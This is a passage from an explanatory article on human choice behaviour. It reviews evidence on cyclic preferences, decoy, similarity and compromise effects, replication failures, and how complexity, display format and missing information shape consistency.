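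The experiments may also have taught people particular ways of choosing. In the 22-person study, Birnbaum included a choice between a sure $8 and a lottery paying $10, $9 or $8, which never pays less and usually pays more. Five students picked the worse option more than half the time on this and a similar question, and all five also preferred the safer lottery in the main experiment. Birnbaum suggests that repeated choices between safe and risky lotteries led them to look for the safe one without comparing prizes. The 2023 experiment added questions in which the safer lottery was clearly better, which may have changed how people approached the task.

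### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, combine choice proportions with response times. They assume that noise makes the strength of a person's preference vary from one choice to the next, and they define her underlying preference as the average. A person might choose x over y most of the time but prefer y on average, if her preference for x is usually weak and her occasional preference for y is strong. Choice proportions can't reveal this, but response times might, because people usually choose faster when their preference is stronger.

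Let p(x,y) be the proportion of choices that favor x, and let F(x,y)(t) be the fraction of those choices made within time t. The data reveal a preference for x over y if, for every t,

p(x,y) × F(x,y)(t) ≥ p(y,x) × F(y,x)(t).

In other words, whatever deadline we set, the person has chosen x at least as often as y in the decisions made before it. The preference is strict if she has chosen x more often than y before at least one deadline.

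To see why this works, let V be the strength of her preference for x over y on a particular occasion. She chooses x if V is positive and y if it is negative. The average of V is

E[V] = ∫₀^∞ [P(V > s) − P(V < −s)] ds.

If stronger preferences always produce faster choices, the decisions made before a given deadline are those in which V is further from zero than some value s. The condition on response times then guarantees that the bracket is never negative, so the average can't be negative. This holds even if the noise is lopsided or differs between pairs.

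Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing datasets, both with gambles similar to Tversky's. In the first, from Davis-Stober and colleagues, 60 people each made 960 choices. In the second, from Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people each made 200 relevant choices in a brain scanner.

One participant in the scanner study chose a 29% chance of $500 over a 32% chance of $475 on 55% of occasions, the $475 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 on 80%, and the $450 gamble over the $500 gamble on 60%. These majority choices form a cycle, but the last pair failed the response-time condition, so the test was inconclusive. Another participant's majority choices also formed a cycle, with proportions of 65%, 90% and 60%, and all three pairs met the condition.

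Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then examined every loop in the two datasets, meaning any sequence of pairs that returns to its starting option. Majority choices violated weak stochastic transitivity on 20.8% of loops in the first dataset and 15.4% in the second. On average across participants, the response-time test confirmed 19.2% of these violations in the first dataset and 39.6% in the second. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain the confirmed violations. The others could be due to noise or cyclic preferences.

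This conclusion depends on how response times relate to preferences. The academic with three meeting places chooses A over B on the two days when they are next to each other in her ranking, and B over A on the day when they are at opposite ends. If the places are evenly spaced and she chooses faster when the difference in distance is bigger, her choices of B will be faster than her choices of A. The condition therefore fails, and the test correctly doesn't detect a cycle. But suppose she picks the nearer place equally quickly whatever the difference in distance. She still chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, so the test reveals a preference for A over B, and likewise for B over C and C over A. These preferences form a cycle, although her ranking was transitive every day.

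Some of the confirmed cycles could also be due to sampling error. The theorem applies to true choice probabilities and response-time distributions, but participants in the scanner study saw each pair only 20 times. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count a preference as revealed if the estimated difference between the two sides of the condition never changes sign. By this rule, the participant with the inconclusive cycle revealed a preference for a 29% chance of $500 over a 32% chance of $475, despite choosing it just 11 times out of 20.

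### What "rare" and "substantial" refer to

The estimates differ partly because they are percentages of different things.

| Data | What the percentage is a share of | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Butler and Pogrebna, ten triples | Sets of three answers | 26.5% |
| Birnbaum's reanalysis, all eleven triples | Estimated true patterns | 18% |
| Birnbaum's reanalysis, four selected triples | Estimated true patterns | 44% |
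| Birnbaum, 22 students, same four triples | Estimated true patterns | 14% |
| Birnbaum, 220 students, same four triples | Estimated true patterns | 3% |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, first dataset | Loops with every preference revealed | 19.2% |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, second dataset | Loops with every preference revealed | 13.8% |

Birnbaum's results and those of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues are much closer than their descriptions suggest, because the two describe shares of different totals. Birnbaum calls violations of transitivity relatively rare because they make up 3% of all estimated preference patterns. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call the proportion of genuine violations substantial, but they mean the 19% to 40% of apparent violations that their test confirms. Multiplying the average rates puts confirmed violations at only about 4% of all loops in the first dataset and 6% in the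 second. These are minimum figures if the test's assumptions hold, because some of the inconclusive loops may also be cyclic.

The rate of cycles is higher when counted by person than by pattern. Seven of Birnbaum's 22 students (32%) had significant cycles, but most of the seven had them only some of the time or on only some of the triples.

The two methods also treat changes of mind differently. Birnbaum counts a cycle that lasts for a few sessions as a true preference during those sessions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues look for a cycle in average preferences over the whole experiment. Their test would not find such a cycle in the student who cycled only at the end, because that student's overall majority choices were transitive on at least three of the four triples.

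The choice of lotteries matters at least as much as the method. Butler and Pogrebna took the triple that had produced the most cycles, swapped the lowest prizes of X and Z, and raised Z's top prize from £27 to £30. Cycles fell from 119 to 42 out of 200. Researchers chose most of these lotteries because they expected them to produce cycles, so the percentages don't estimate how often people's everyday preferences are cyclic.

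## What happens when a third option is added

In Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, students often preferred one lottery to another in a pair, then reversed that preference when a third lottery was added. Marketing researchers have studied such context effects for much longer, mostly with goods that differ in price and quality. They usually distinguish the similarity, attraction and compromise effects. Which effect appears depends on how the new option compares with the original two.

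### The similarity effect

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu criticised Luce's axiom with an example about recordings. Suppose someone picks a recording of a Debussy quartet half the time and a recording of Beethoven's eighth symphony the other half. She is then also offered a recording of the same symphony under a different conductor, which she likes just as much. Luce's axiom requires her to pick each recording a third of the time, so her chance of picking Debussy falls from a half to a third. But if she is undecided between Debussy and Beethoven, a second conductor gives her no reason to pick Debussy less often. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) credit Debreu with anticipating the best-known violation of Luce's model.

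Economists more often tell the story with buses, a version they usually credit to Daniel McFadden. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half its fleet blue. If commuters don't care about colour, Luce's axiom assigns a third of them to each of the car, the red bus and the blue bus. This implies that repainting the buses would make a third of the drivers switch to the bus.

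The same thing can happen with price and quality. The shares in this table are invented, and the third beer is nearly identical to the second.

| Beer | Price | Quality | Share of first two alone | Luce's prediction for all three | Similarity effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.80 | 50 | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| B | $2.60 | 70 | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Near-copy of B | $2.65 | 71 | – | 33% | 25% |

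The near-copy takes its whole share from B, which breaks Luce's axiom but not regularity.

Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects (1972) explains the effect by how people narrow down a menu. The lecture notes *Heuristic Choice Models* set it out roughly as follows:

1. Each option is a set of aspects, and each aspect has a strength.
2. The person picks an aspect at random, with stronger aspects more likely to come up.
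3. She eliminates every option that lacks it.
4. She repeats this until one option is left.

For the commuters, "car" and "bus" are equally strong aspects, and the two colours are equally weak ones. About half the time, "car" comes up first and eliminates both buses. Otherwise, "bus" nearly always comes up first and eliminates the car, and the colours then decide between the buses. The car therefore keeps its 50% and each bus gets 25%. If no two options share an aspect, the theory gives the same probabilities as Luce's formula.

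Near-copies also cause problems when people choose between only two options. The lecture notes give the example of a trip to Paris, a trip to Rome, and the same trip to Paris plus a dollar. Each trip has a strength of 1,000 and the dollar has a strength of 1. The person always prefers Paris plus a dollar to Paris alone, since the dollar is the only difference. But she chooses Paris over Rome 50% of the time, and Paris plus a dollar over Rome with probability 1,001/2,001, barely more than 50%. Strong stochastic transitivity would require her to choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome 100% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model cannot fit these choices either.

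### The attraction effect

Elimination by aspects always satisfies regularity, and for a long time people's choices seemed to as well. In a 1963 experiment with gambles, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak found violations of Luce's axiom but not of regularity. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, suspected that researchers had missed violations of regularity because they added options people liked. Such an option takes share from the others, which can hide any increase it causes in their appeal. Their experiments therefore added options that almost nobody would choose.

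In their experiment, 153 business students chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. Every menu contained a target and a competitor, each better on one of two attributes. Most also contained a decoy, which was inferior to the target but not to the competitor. The table gives their example for beer, with four possible decoys. The last column shows how much each type of decoy raised the target's share on average across the six products.

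| Option | Price | Quality | Target's gain, all products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 | – |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 | – |
| Decoy with lower quality | $1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| Decoy with much lower quality | $1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| Decoy with higher price | $2.20 | 50 | 4 points |
| Decoy worse on both | $2.20 | 40 | 8 points |

The target's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, and the average gain across all 24 was 9.2 percentage points. Students chose the decoy only 2% of the time. The results varied a great deal. One decoy raised the cheaper beer's share from 43% to 63%, while another lowered it to 35%.

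The attraction effect violates regularity, and therefore Luce's axiom too. If nobody picks the decoy, any change in the other two options' shares violates regularity, because one share must have risen. The finding is interesting because the gain usually went to the option Huber and colleagues had predicted.

The decoy's effect was much weaker when the same people chose both with and without it. Two weeks after their first choices, 93 students chose again without the decoys. In 109 cases, a student picked the target on one occasion and the competitor on the other, and in 63% of these the student picked the target when the decoy was present. The target's overall share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Huber and colleagues suggest that some students repeated their earlier choices.

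*Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) found larger effects among 372 students. A $1.90 beer with a quality rating of 65 got 31% of choices against a $2.80 beer rated 75. Its share rose to 43% when there was a third beer inferior only to it, and fell to 19% when the third beer was inferior only to the $2.80 one.

Simonson proposed that people who can't decide look for a reason to choose, and that being clearly better than the decoy is a reason that is easy to defend. He told some students that classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification. The decoy's effect on a brand's share was about 17 percentage points larger in this group than among students who answered anonymously.

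### The compromise effect

The same experiment included menus without a decoy. All the students could choose between two mid-priced televisions, but some also had an expensive option and others a cheap one.

| Television | Price | Picture quality | Share with the $503 set on the menu | Share with the $146 set on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $503 | 100 | 26% | – |
| B | $350 | 85 | 51% | 43% |
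| C | $299 | 80 | 23% | 48% |
| D | $146 | 65 | – | 9% |

The shares for A and D are what remains after subtracting the shares for B and C. When the expensive set was offered, B was in the middle and was chosen more than twice as often as C. When the cheap set was offered, C was in the middle and was chosen slightly more often than B. Across 11 comparisons in five product categories, an option's share was 17.5 points higher on average when it was in the middle, and nine of the differences were statistically significant.

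The compromise effect always breaks Luce's axiom, because the odds between two options depend on the third. It breaks regularity only if the middle option gains more from being in the middle than it loses to the newcomer. The television results come close to breaking regularity but don't. Regularity requires B to get at least 51% against C alone, and C to get at least 48% against B alone. Both can hold because these minimums add up to 99%, just under 100%.

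Simonson added options that people could see but not choose, so the added option could not take any of the choices. Students chose between two calculator batteries, one lasting 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion and one lasting 14 hours with a 4% chance. Among students who also saw an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion, 66% chose the 12-hour battery. Among those who instead saw an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6% risk, only 40% did. Both groups chose between the same two batteries, so no mixture of fixed rankings of those batteries can explain the difference.

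### Failures to replicate

Most evidence for the attraction effect came from menus like the ones above, in which two numbers describe each product. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) tested it with things people could taste, see or recognise. In 19 studies with jelly beans, popcorn, hotel rooms, fruit and other goods, they found no attraction effect. When they offered people cherry and grape Kool-Aid, 53% chose grape. Adding a watered-down grape drink cut this to 39%, although the drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

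The researchers then varied only how they presented the options. In two studies, people chose between a safe gamble and a riskier one, sometimes with a decoy that was worse than the riskier gamble. Some people saw the chances of winning as percentages, and others saw them as shaded parts of a disc. In a third study, people chose between televisions, with picture quality shown by either a rating or a photo.

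| Study | Format | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gambles | Percentages | 14% | 28% |
| First gambles | Discs | 24% | 26% |
| Second gambles | Percentages | 21% | 37% |
| Second gambles | Discs | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Ratings | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Photos | 53% | 35% |

The decoy helped the target every time both attributes were numbers, but never significantly when one was visual. Frederick and colleagues repeated the television study with 4,033 web users. After adjusting for people who seemed to answer at random, they again found an attraction effect with ratings but none with photos.

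Across 38 studies, they found the effect in four of five tests with purely numerical descriptions, two of five that combined numbers with pictures or words, and none of the 27 where people could see, taste or otherwise experience at least one attribute. They also failed to reproduce several well-known demonstrations, including one from Dan Ariely's *Predictably Irrational* in which a decoy raised the target's share from 32% to 84%.

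In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect, using 23 classes of product. They got only 11 reliable effects, fewer than expected given the studies' statistical power. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect substantially smaller.

Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that a decoy can't be expected to matter when people care much more about something else, or when they are unlikely to notice that it is inferior. He adds that properly designed studies often do find the effect when price is one of the attributes. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) quote a similar reply from Huber and colleagues, who ran the 1982 experiment, that a decoy does little if the person already has a clear preference between the target and the competitor.

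These replies explain some of the failures. In the hotel study, 13% of people chose the decoy, so quite a few must not have considered it inferior. But the replies don't explain the results for gambles. Of the 324 people who saw a decoy among the discs, only one picked it. Without the decoy, choices were also more evenly split with discs than with percentages, which if anything suggests weaker preferences. The decoy should therefore have worked at least as well with discs as with percentages, but it had almost no effect.

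The attraction effect may not require numbers, however. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) describes three online experiments in which people saw the options as points on a scatterplot. Two found good evidence of the effect and the third was inconclusive. A scatterplot contains no table of numbers, but it clearly shows when one option is worse than another on a given attribute. According to *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023), the effect had seemed large, replicable and applicable in the field until these failures, and another in 2021, raised doubts about its scope.

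### When the decoy hurts the target

Frederick and colleagues use the term "repulsion effect" for the opposite result, in which a decoy lowers the target's share. In their clearest case, Volvic bottled water fell from 70% to 52% of choices when they added "Duck Fart Spring Water" to the menu. Only 2% chose the new water, so the competitor's share rose from 30% to 46%. Repulsion of this kind breaks regularity, as attraction does, but the competitor gains instead of the target.

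*Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* reports that repulsion is more likely when people see attributes in a non-numerical form, and that it may depend on how their eyes move between options. How the options are arranged on the screen also seems to matter, which makes studies hard to compare. One explanation, from Simonson, is that a bad option makes similar options less appealing, as watery grape Kool-Aid might put people off grape flavor.

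### Comparing options two at a time

A decoy may help in one format and hurt in another because, as many theories assume, people compare options in pairs rather than evaluating the whole menu at once. Noguchi and Stewart (2014) tracked people's eye movements as they chose among three options and concluded that "alternatives are repeatedly compared in pairs on single dimensions" (quoted in *Pairwise Attribute Normalization*, 2019).

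Even a very simple procedure of this sort can produce an attraction effect. Suppose someone picks the target over the competitor 50% of the time, the competitor over the decoy 60% of the time, and the target over the decoy every time. Given all three options, she compares two at random, keeps the winner and compares it with the remaining option. If she starts with the competitor and the decoy, the decoy eliminates the competitor 40% of the time, before the competitor has faced the target, and then always loses to the target. The target also wins half of the other 60% of cases, so its overall chance is 70%. If she starts with either of the other pairs, its chance is 50%. Averaged over the three possible starting pairs, the target's share is about 57%, up from 50% without the decoy.

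Huber and colleagues also considered whether people choose by counting how many comparisons each option wins on each attribute. This explanation fits their results poorly. The decoy that is worse than the target on both attributes gives the target the most wins, so it should have helped most, but its effect was only 8 points. The lower-quality decoy and the higher-priced decoy should have helped equally, but the gains were 13 points and 4 points, respectively.

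Rath, Srivastava and Srinivasan tested the pairwise account in *A Self-directed Expanded Judgment Paradigm* (2026) by controlling which pairs people could compare. Participants saw three blurred options and clicked a button to reveal two of them. They had to say which was better before the pair blurred again, and could look at pairs as often as they liked before making a final choice. Rath and colleagues counted only final choices of the target or the competitor, so a target share above 50% indicates attraction. In the first experiment, 40 people chose between consumer goods described by attributes such as price and quality. The target's share was 54.6%, a small but statistically significant effect.

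The second experiment disabled one of the three comparisons on each trial. Twenty people saw boxes that each contained a vertical and a horizontal bar, and had to choose the box with the greatest total length. Before the final choice, the computer showed each box alone for long enough to make the total viewing time equal for all boxes.

| Disabled comparison | Target's share |
|---|---|
| Competitor and decoy | 57.2% |
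| Target and competitor | 52.0% |
| Target and decoy | 42.0% |

The decoy was smaller than both other options, so either one easily won a comparison with it. When people could compare the decoy only with the target, the target did better than the competitor. When they could compare it only with the competitor, the effect reversed. With both comparisons available, the target's 52.0% share was not reliably different from 50%. This is good evidence that the choice of comparisons can cause context effects, but the study had only 20 people, and they judged bar lengths, which have a right answer, rather than expressing preferences. The researchers had also treated the full reversal as an exploratory question.

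The result also suggests one reason decoys work better with price and quality. It is easy to see that a $1.80 beer rated 50 is better than a $1.80 decoy rated 40, but much harder to tell whether the competitor, a $2.60 beer rated 70, is better than the decoy. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, develop a related idea into a general model where comparisons get less precise as the trade-offs between options get sharper. Their model produces context effects, among other regularities, without assuming that the menu changes what people want.

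Other theories do not use explicit pairwise contests. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend model choice as a process in which attention moves between attributes while a preference for each option builds up over time. Their model reproduces the similarity, attraction and compromise effects with one set of principles. This is hard to do because adding a similar option makes the existing option it resembles less likely to be chosen in the similarity effect, but more likely in the attraction and compromise effects.

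### Could these shifts be reasonable?

Erna, the dinner guest who takes an apple only if there is also an orange, has a good reason to let the menu influence her. Huber and colleagues take two more examples from a 1974 paper by Corbin and Marley. A woman in a small town doesn't want a hat that a neighbour could also buy, so she is less likely to choose a hat if the shop has a duplicate. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish may order it once the restaurant adds a more expensive one. Both people have stable preferences about something other than the hat or the dish.

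People can also learn about the market from a menu. Someone who knows nothing about beer might infer from a $3.00 six-pack that $2.60 is a normal price, or assume that every brand on the shelf has buyers. Simonson's middle options also appeal to people who are unsure of their own tastes, because choosing one limits how wrong they can be.

But the experiments left people less to learn from the menu than this defence requires. Simonson printed the range of each attribute across all brands on the market next to the options, and still found strong attraction and compromise effects. Students choosing among three calculators, for example, could see that the number of functions ran from 6 to 98 across the market, so they didn't have to infer the range from the menu. Gambles are an even better test, because people need to know only the prize and the chance of winning. Simonson reports that two studies,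 one by Payne, Bettman and himself and one by Tversky, found significant attraction effects with gambles that people played for money.

The effect of format is also hard to reconcile with learning. If people learned something useful about a 28% chance of $516 from seeing a 23% chance of $507, they should have learned it whether they saw percentages or discs. Similarly, Rath and colleagues' participants saw all three boxes on every trial, for equal lengths of time, yet their choices shifted in opposite directions depending on which comparison was missing.

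The best argument that these choices are reasonable is probably that people with no clear preference still have to choose somehow. If someone likes two beers equally, choosing the one that is obviously better than a third does her no harm. This would explain why the effect fades when people have strong preferences. It also means that the share of people who choose an option in such an experiment is poor evidence of how much they value it.

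### Transitive pairs, inconsistent triples

Transitivity only requires choices from pairs to be consistent with one another. Suppose a shopper who sees two of Simonson's televisions always buys the cheaper one. Her pairwise choices are transitive because she ranks the $146 set first, then the $299, $350 and $503 sets. But when she sees three, she always buys the middle-priced one. From the $503, $350 and $299 sets she buys the $350 one, although she would buy the $299 set if offered only those two. As *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) points out, neither option in a pair is more extreme than the other, so pairwise choices cannot reveal a dislike of extremes.

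The same gap exists for choice probabilities. The person who compares beers two at a time chooses the target over the competitor 50% of the time, the competitor over the decoy 60% and the target over the decoy 100%. These figures satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, so she would pass both of the tests that Regenwetter and Ranyard disagreed about. A mixture of fixed rankings could produce all her pairwise choices, but no such mixture could also produce her choices from the full menu, where the target's share rises to 57%.

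## How difficulty, display and menu length affect consistency

Context effects can appear even on simple menus with three options and two attributes. Many everyday choices are harder, and researchers may call a choice complex for several reasons. The options may have more attributes, or sharper trade-offs between the same attributes. The display may make it difficult to evaluate an option as a whole, or leave out some of the facts. The menu may also be longer. Some of these features only make people's choices noisier, while others can make their preferences cyclic.

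### Sharper trade-offs

Comparing two options is easy if one is better in every respect, and hard if each has large advantages that nearly cancel out. Shubatt and Yang turn this idea into a measure. When an option's value U is the sum of the values of its attributes, they divide the overall difference between two options by the total of the differences on each attribute, ignoring their signs:

|U(x) − U(y)| / (|u₁(x) − u₁(y)| + … + |uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)|).

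The ratio is 1 if one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute, and 0 if the advantages cancel exactly. The lower the ratio, the closer the model's choice probability is to 50%.

A hypothetical shopper is choosing among the beers from the experiment by Huber and colleagues, plus one extra beer, and values each point of quality at 5 cents.

| Comparison | Gain in quality | Extra cost | Net gain | Total of differences | Ratio |
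|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.60 beer rated 70 over $1.80 beer rated 50 | $1.00 | $0.80 | $0.20 | $1.80 | 0.11 |
| $1.90 beer rated 56 over $1.80 beer rated 50 | $0.30 | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.40 | 0.50 |
| $1.80 beer rated 50 over $1.80 beer rated 40 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 1.00 |
| $2.60 beer rated 70 over $1.80 beer rated 40 | $1.50 | $0.80 | $0.70 | $2.30 | 0.30 |

In the first two rows, the better beer is worth 20 cents more. If scores measure value, a Bradley-Terry model predicts the same choice probability for both rows, but Shubatt and Yang's model predicts many more mistakes in the first row. The last two rows violate strong stochastic transitivity because the shopper picks the $2.60 beer, the most valuable of the three, over the worst beer less reliably than she picks the $1.80 beer rated 50 over that same beer. Her majority choices are still never cyclic, because she always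 picks the more valuable option more than half the time.

In a series of choice experiments, the model explained much of the difference between problems in how inconsistently people chose. Shubatt and Yang also reversed some classic patterns of behaviour by changing the trade-offs, as the model predicted.

When people choose between lotteries, it is hard to tell an error from an unusual taste. Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, avoided this problem by using a task with a right answer. They offered people a fixed bonus for identifying which of two lotteries had the higher expected value, and collected answers to 2,220 problems. They built an index that predicts the error rate from features of the lotteries. They assume that whatever makes expected values hard to compare also makes it hard for people to work out which lottery they prefer.

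The most important feature by far is what they call excess dissimilarity. For lotteries with equally likely prizes, it can be calculated in three steps:

1. Put each lottery's prizes in order and match them up, best with best and worst with worst.
2. Average the gaps, ignoring which lottery is ahead.
3. Subtract the difference in expected value.

In Butler and Pogrebna's most cyclic triple, X pays £15, £15 or £3 and Z pays £27, £5 or £5. Position by position, their payoffs differ by £12, £10 and £2, an average of £8. Their expected values differ by £1.33, and the average gap exceeds this by £6.67. This excess would be zero if one lottery were better at every position.

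Enke and Shubatt tested the index on about a million decisions across 11,000 other problems. Its correlation with how often people changed their answer to the same problem was 0.56. Inconsistent answers and choices of the lottery with the lower expected value were each 35 to 39 percentage points more frequent at very high complexity than at very low complexity. The index explained 1.8 to 12.4 times as much of the variation in inconsistency and other signs of error as closeness to indifference did. They estimated closeness to indifference with prospect theory, a leading theory of risky choice. This comparison slightly favors the index because the difference in expected value makes up a small part of the index.

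People may split evenly between two options because they find them hard to compare, rather than because they like them equally. The noise from hard comparisons can also look like a preference. Suppose people who care only about expected value choose between a lottery and a sure payment slightly below its expected value. Making the lottery more variable makes the comparison harder and pushes their choices towards 50%. Fewer of them now pick the lottery, so they seem to dislike risk.

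### More attributes to combine

In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) propose that people choosing between options with several attributes consider one attribute at a time and give less weight to the weaker option's value on each. They call this selective integration. Their example uses three holidays, with higher scores being better.

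| Attribute | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Expense | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Culture | 10 | 20 | 15 |

Each holiday has a total score of 45. Suppose a person reduces the weaker score on each attribute by a fraction w. When she compares A with B, A scores higher on weather and expense, so she reduces only its 10 for culture, and its total is 45 − 10w. B scores lower on the other two attributes, so its total is 45 − 25w. A therefore leads B by 15w. By the same calculation, B leads C by 15w and C leads A by 15w, so her preferences form a cycle whenever w is above zero.

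The flat-hunter who counts attributes would also choose in this cycle. But she would be indifferent between an option scoring 20 and 10 and one scoring 15 and 15, since each wins on one attribute. Selective integration predicts a preference for the uneven option, because when the lower score on each attribute is fully discounted, the uneven option totals 20 and the even one 15. Participants favoured options with more variable scores, and in the experiment where the researchers compared the two models, attribute counting was not the best model for any participant.

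In that experiment, 28 people watched two streams of nine bars, one pair every 0.4 seconds, and said which stream was taller on average. On some trials, the averages were equal but one stream had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs. People chose that stream 61% to 63% of the time. Slowing the bars to one pair per second in another experiment made little difference, so the bias wasn't just due to the fast pace. In a third experiment, the bias was stronger with 12 pairs than with six. This is some of the most direct evidence that having more to combine strengthens a tendency that can produce cycles, although the experiment did not test for cycles.

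In the fourth experiment, bars showed the intelligence, motivation and experience of job candidates. Most of the 21 participants saw each pair of candidates 162 times, compared with 20 times in Tversky's experiment. Eleven people significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, ten of them in the predicted direction. Only three significantly violated the triangle inequality, but two of those violations were very large. One person chose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 81% and C over A 82%.

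The attributes appeared in a random order, and people gave more weight to the last one they saw. This could produce a cycle in the same way as the adviser's changing classrooms, because an option that is better on two of three attributes will be better on the last one two-thirds of the time. Tsetsos and colleagues simulated people who had this bias and as much noise as the real participants, but who did not discount weaker values. The simulated choices were close to 50:50. Even for the two participants with the largest predicted deviations, only 3.2% and 0.15% of simulated sessions had significant violations.

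Tsetsos and colleagues argue that discounting can make a noisy decision maker more accurate, even though it throws away information. Suppose holiday A scores 12 for culture instead of 10, so A is worth 47 and B is worth 45. A person who counts everything equally gives A a lead of 2. If she halves the lower value on each attribute, A gets 20 + 15 + 6 = 41 and B gets 7.5 + 5 + 20 = 32.5, a lead of 8.5. Random noise in her adding up is much less likely to reverse the larger lead. However, discounting sometimes favours the worse option, when that option wins on more attributes. In their simulations, these errors made discounting less accurate overall when the only noise was in the values themselves. When there was also noise in the adding up, some discounting gave the most accurate choices, and the best amount increased with that noise.

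Across the four experiments, people with more of this later noise also discounted more, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81. The researchers estimated both quantities from the same choices, but they found no such correlation when they fitted the model to simulated data, so it is probably not an artefact of the method. It still doesn't show that people discount because of this noise. The argument also assumes that the brain can't amplify both options' values equally, which would protect against noise without discarding anything. Tsetsos and colleagues think this would take too much energy.

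### How the display groups information

Participants in these experiments saw one attribute at a time, which encouraged them to compare options attribute by attribute. Other displays can help people add up each option separately. Each option then has a single total, so preferences based on those totals can't form a cycle.

Pessach, Tsetsos and colleagues (2026), in *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice*, tested this idea in three experiments, including a preregistered replication. They put all the information for each choice on one screen, so the order of the attributes could not create a false cycle. *Violations of choice transitivity depend on "within-attribute" vs. "within-alternative" processes* (2023), an earlier account of the work, reports that students violated transitivity more often when the same information was grouped by attribute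 than when it was grouped by option. People differed a great deal, but the 2026 paper reports that adherence to transitivity was "much enhanced" when the display helped them evaluate each option as a whole. Two models of mental shortcuts explained the remaining violations.

This is especially good evidence because Regenwetter, the leading critic of earlier claims about cycles, is one of the four authors. They found violations even when they used the strict method that he and his colleagues had recommended in 2011. The result also suggests that a given set of options has no single rate of cycles, since regrouping the same facts can change the rate.

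A display may affect some people's consistency more than others'. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) asked people to divide money between themselves and their best friend, at exchange rates that changed from trial to trial. If someone picks one division when she could have afforded another, she should not later pick the second when the first would cost less. The researchers scored each person by how much money she wasted by violating this rule. Each person did the task once with a diagram, once with a slider and once with a list of possible divisions, and then repeated all three versions.

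In Nitsch and colleagues' larger study, with 148 people, consistency scores from different displays agreed at only 0.37 to 0.41, where 1 would be perfect. Scores from two rounds with the same display did not agree much better, at 0.43 to 0.52, so on this measure changing the display added little to the ordinary variation between rounds. The difference was larger on a second measure, the number of choices that fit together consistently (0.28 to 0.32 between displays, and 0.34 to 0.64 with the same one). The researchers attribute the low figures mainly to how similar most people's scores were, not to large measurement errors. It may therefore be hard to tell from a single session who is generally more consistent.

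### Missing and unfamiliar attributes

Shoppers often know the price of every product but the reliability of only some. Kivetz and Simonson (2000), in *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, studied such gaps with sets of three options in which each pair could be compared directly on only one attribute. The values below are invented, but their pattern is similar to that of the health clubs in the experiments.

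| Attribute | Club A | Club B | Club C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Excellent | Average | Unknown |
| Driving time | Unknown | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Annual fee | $400 | Unknown | $250 |

If people focus on the attribute they can compare directly, they will choose A over B for its equipment, B over C for its shorter drive and C over A for its lower fee. In a series of studies with about 3,000 people at a major airport and a science museum, Kivetz and Simonson found that missing information often led to such intransitive preferences.

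People can still rank options consistently when information is missing. Someone who assumes an average value for each unknown, and sticks to it, can give each club a single total and rank the clubs by it. Her choices can form a cycle only if she treats the same gap differently in different comparisons. Kivetz and Simonson found that people tended to interpret missing values in whatever way supported the option that was better on the shared attribute. A person might dismiss the unknown drive to club A when A has better equipment than B, but worry about it when A is more expensive than C. People who considered how important each attribute was before choosing were less affected, as were those who generally enjoy thinking hard.

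In some of the studies, different people made each of the three comparisons. For such data, Kivetz and Simonson suggest estimating the share of individuals with cyclic preferences by multiplying the three choice shares. If 65% of one group choose A over B, 65% of another choose B over C and 65% of a third choose C over A, the estimate is 27%. But this assumes that the choices are independent. Condorcet's three voters produce two-thirds majorities on every pair, which would give an estimate of 30%, although none of them has cyclic preferences.

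Other studies avoided this problem by having each person make all three choices. In those studies, people were least likely to choose the option that was better on the shared attribute when they reached the last pair. Kivetz and Simonson think some people remembered their earlier answers and wanted to seem consistent. If so, the studies underestimated how often missing information produces cycles.

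Some cycles may come from sensible inferences. Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie (2015) argue in *Transitivity in Context* that when an attribute is unfamiliar, people reasonably use the available options to judge what counts as a good value. Suppose a shopper sees air purifiers rated 100, 200 and 300 for airflow, priced at $100, $130 and $160. She doesn't know what a normal rating is, so in any pair she considers the higher one good and the lower one poor, and she would pay up to $40 more for a good one. She picks 200 over 100 and 300 over 200, because each upgrade costs $30, but she picks 100 over 300, because that upgrade costs $60.

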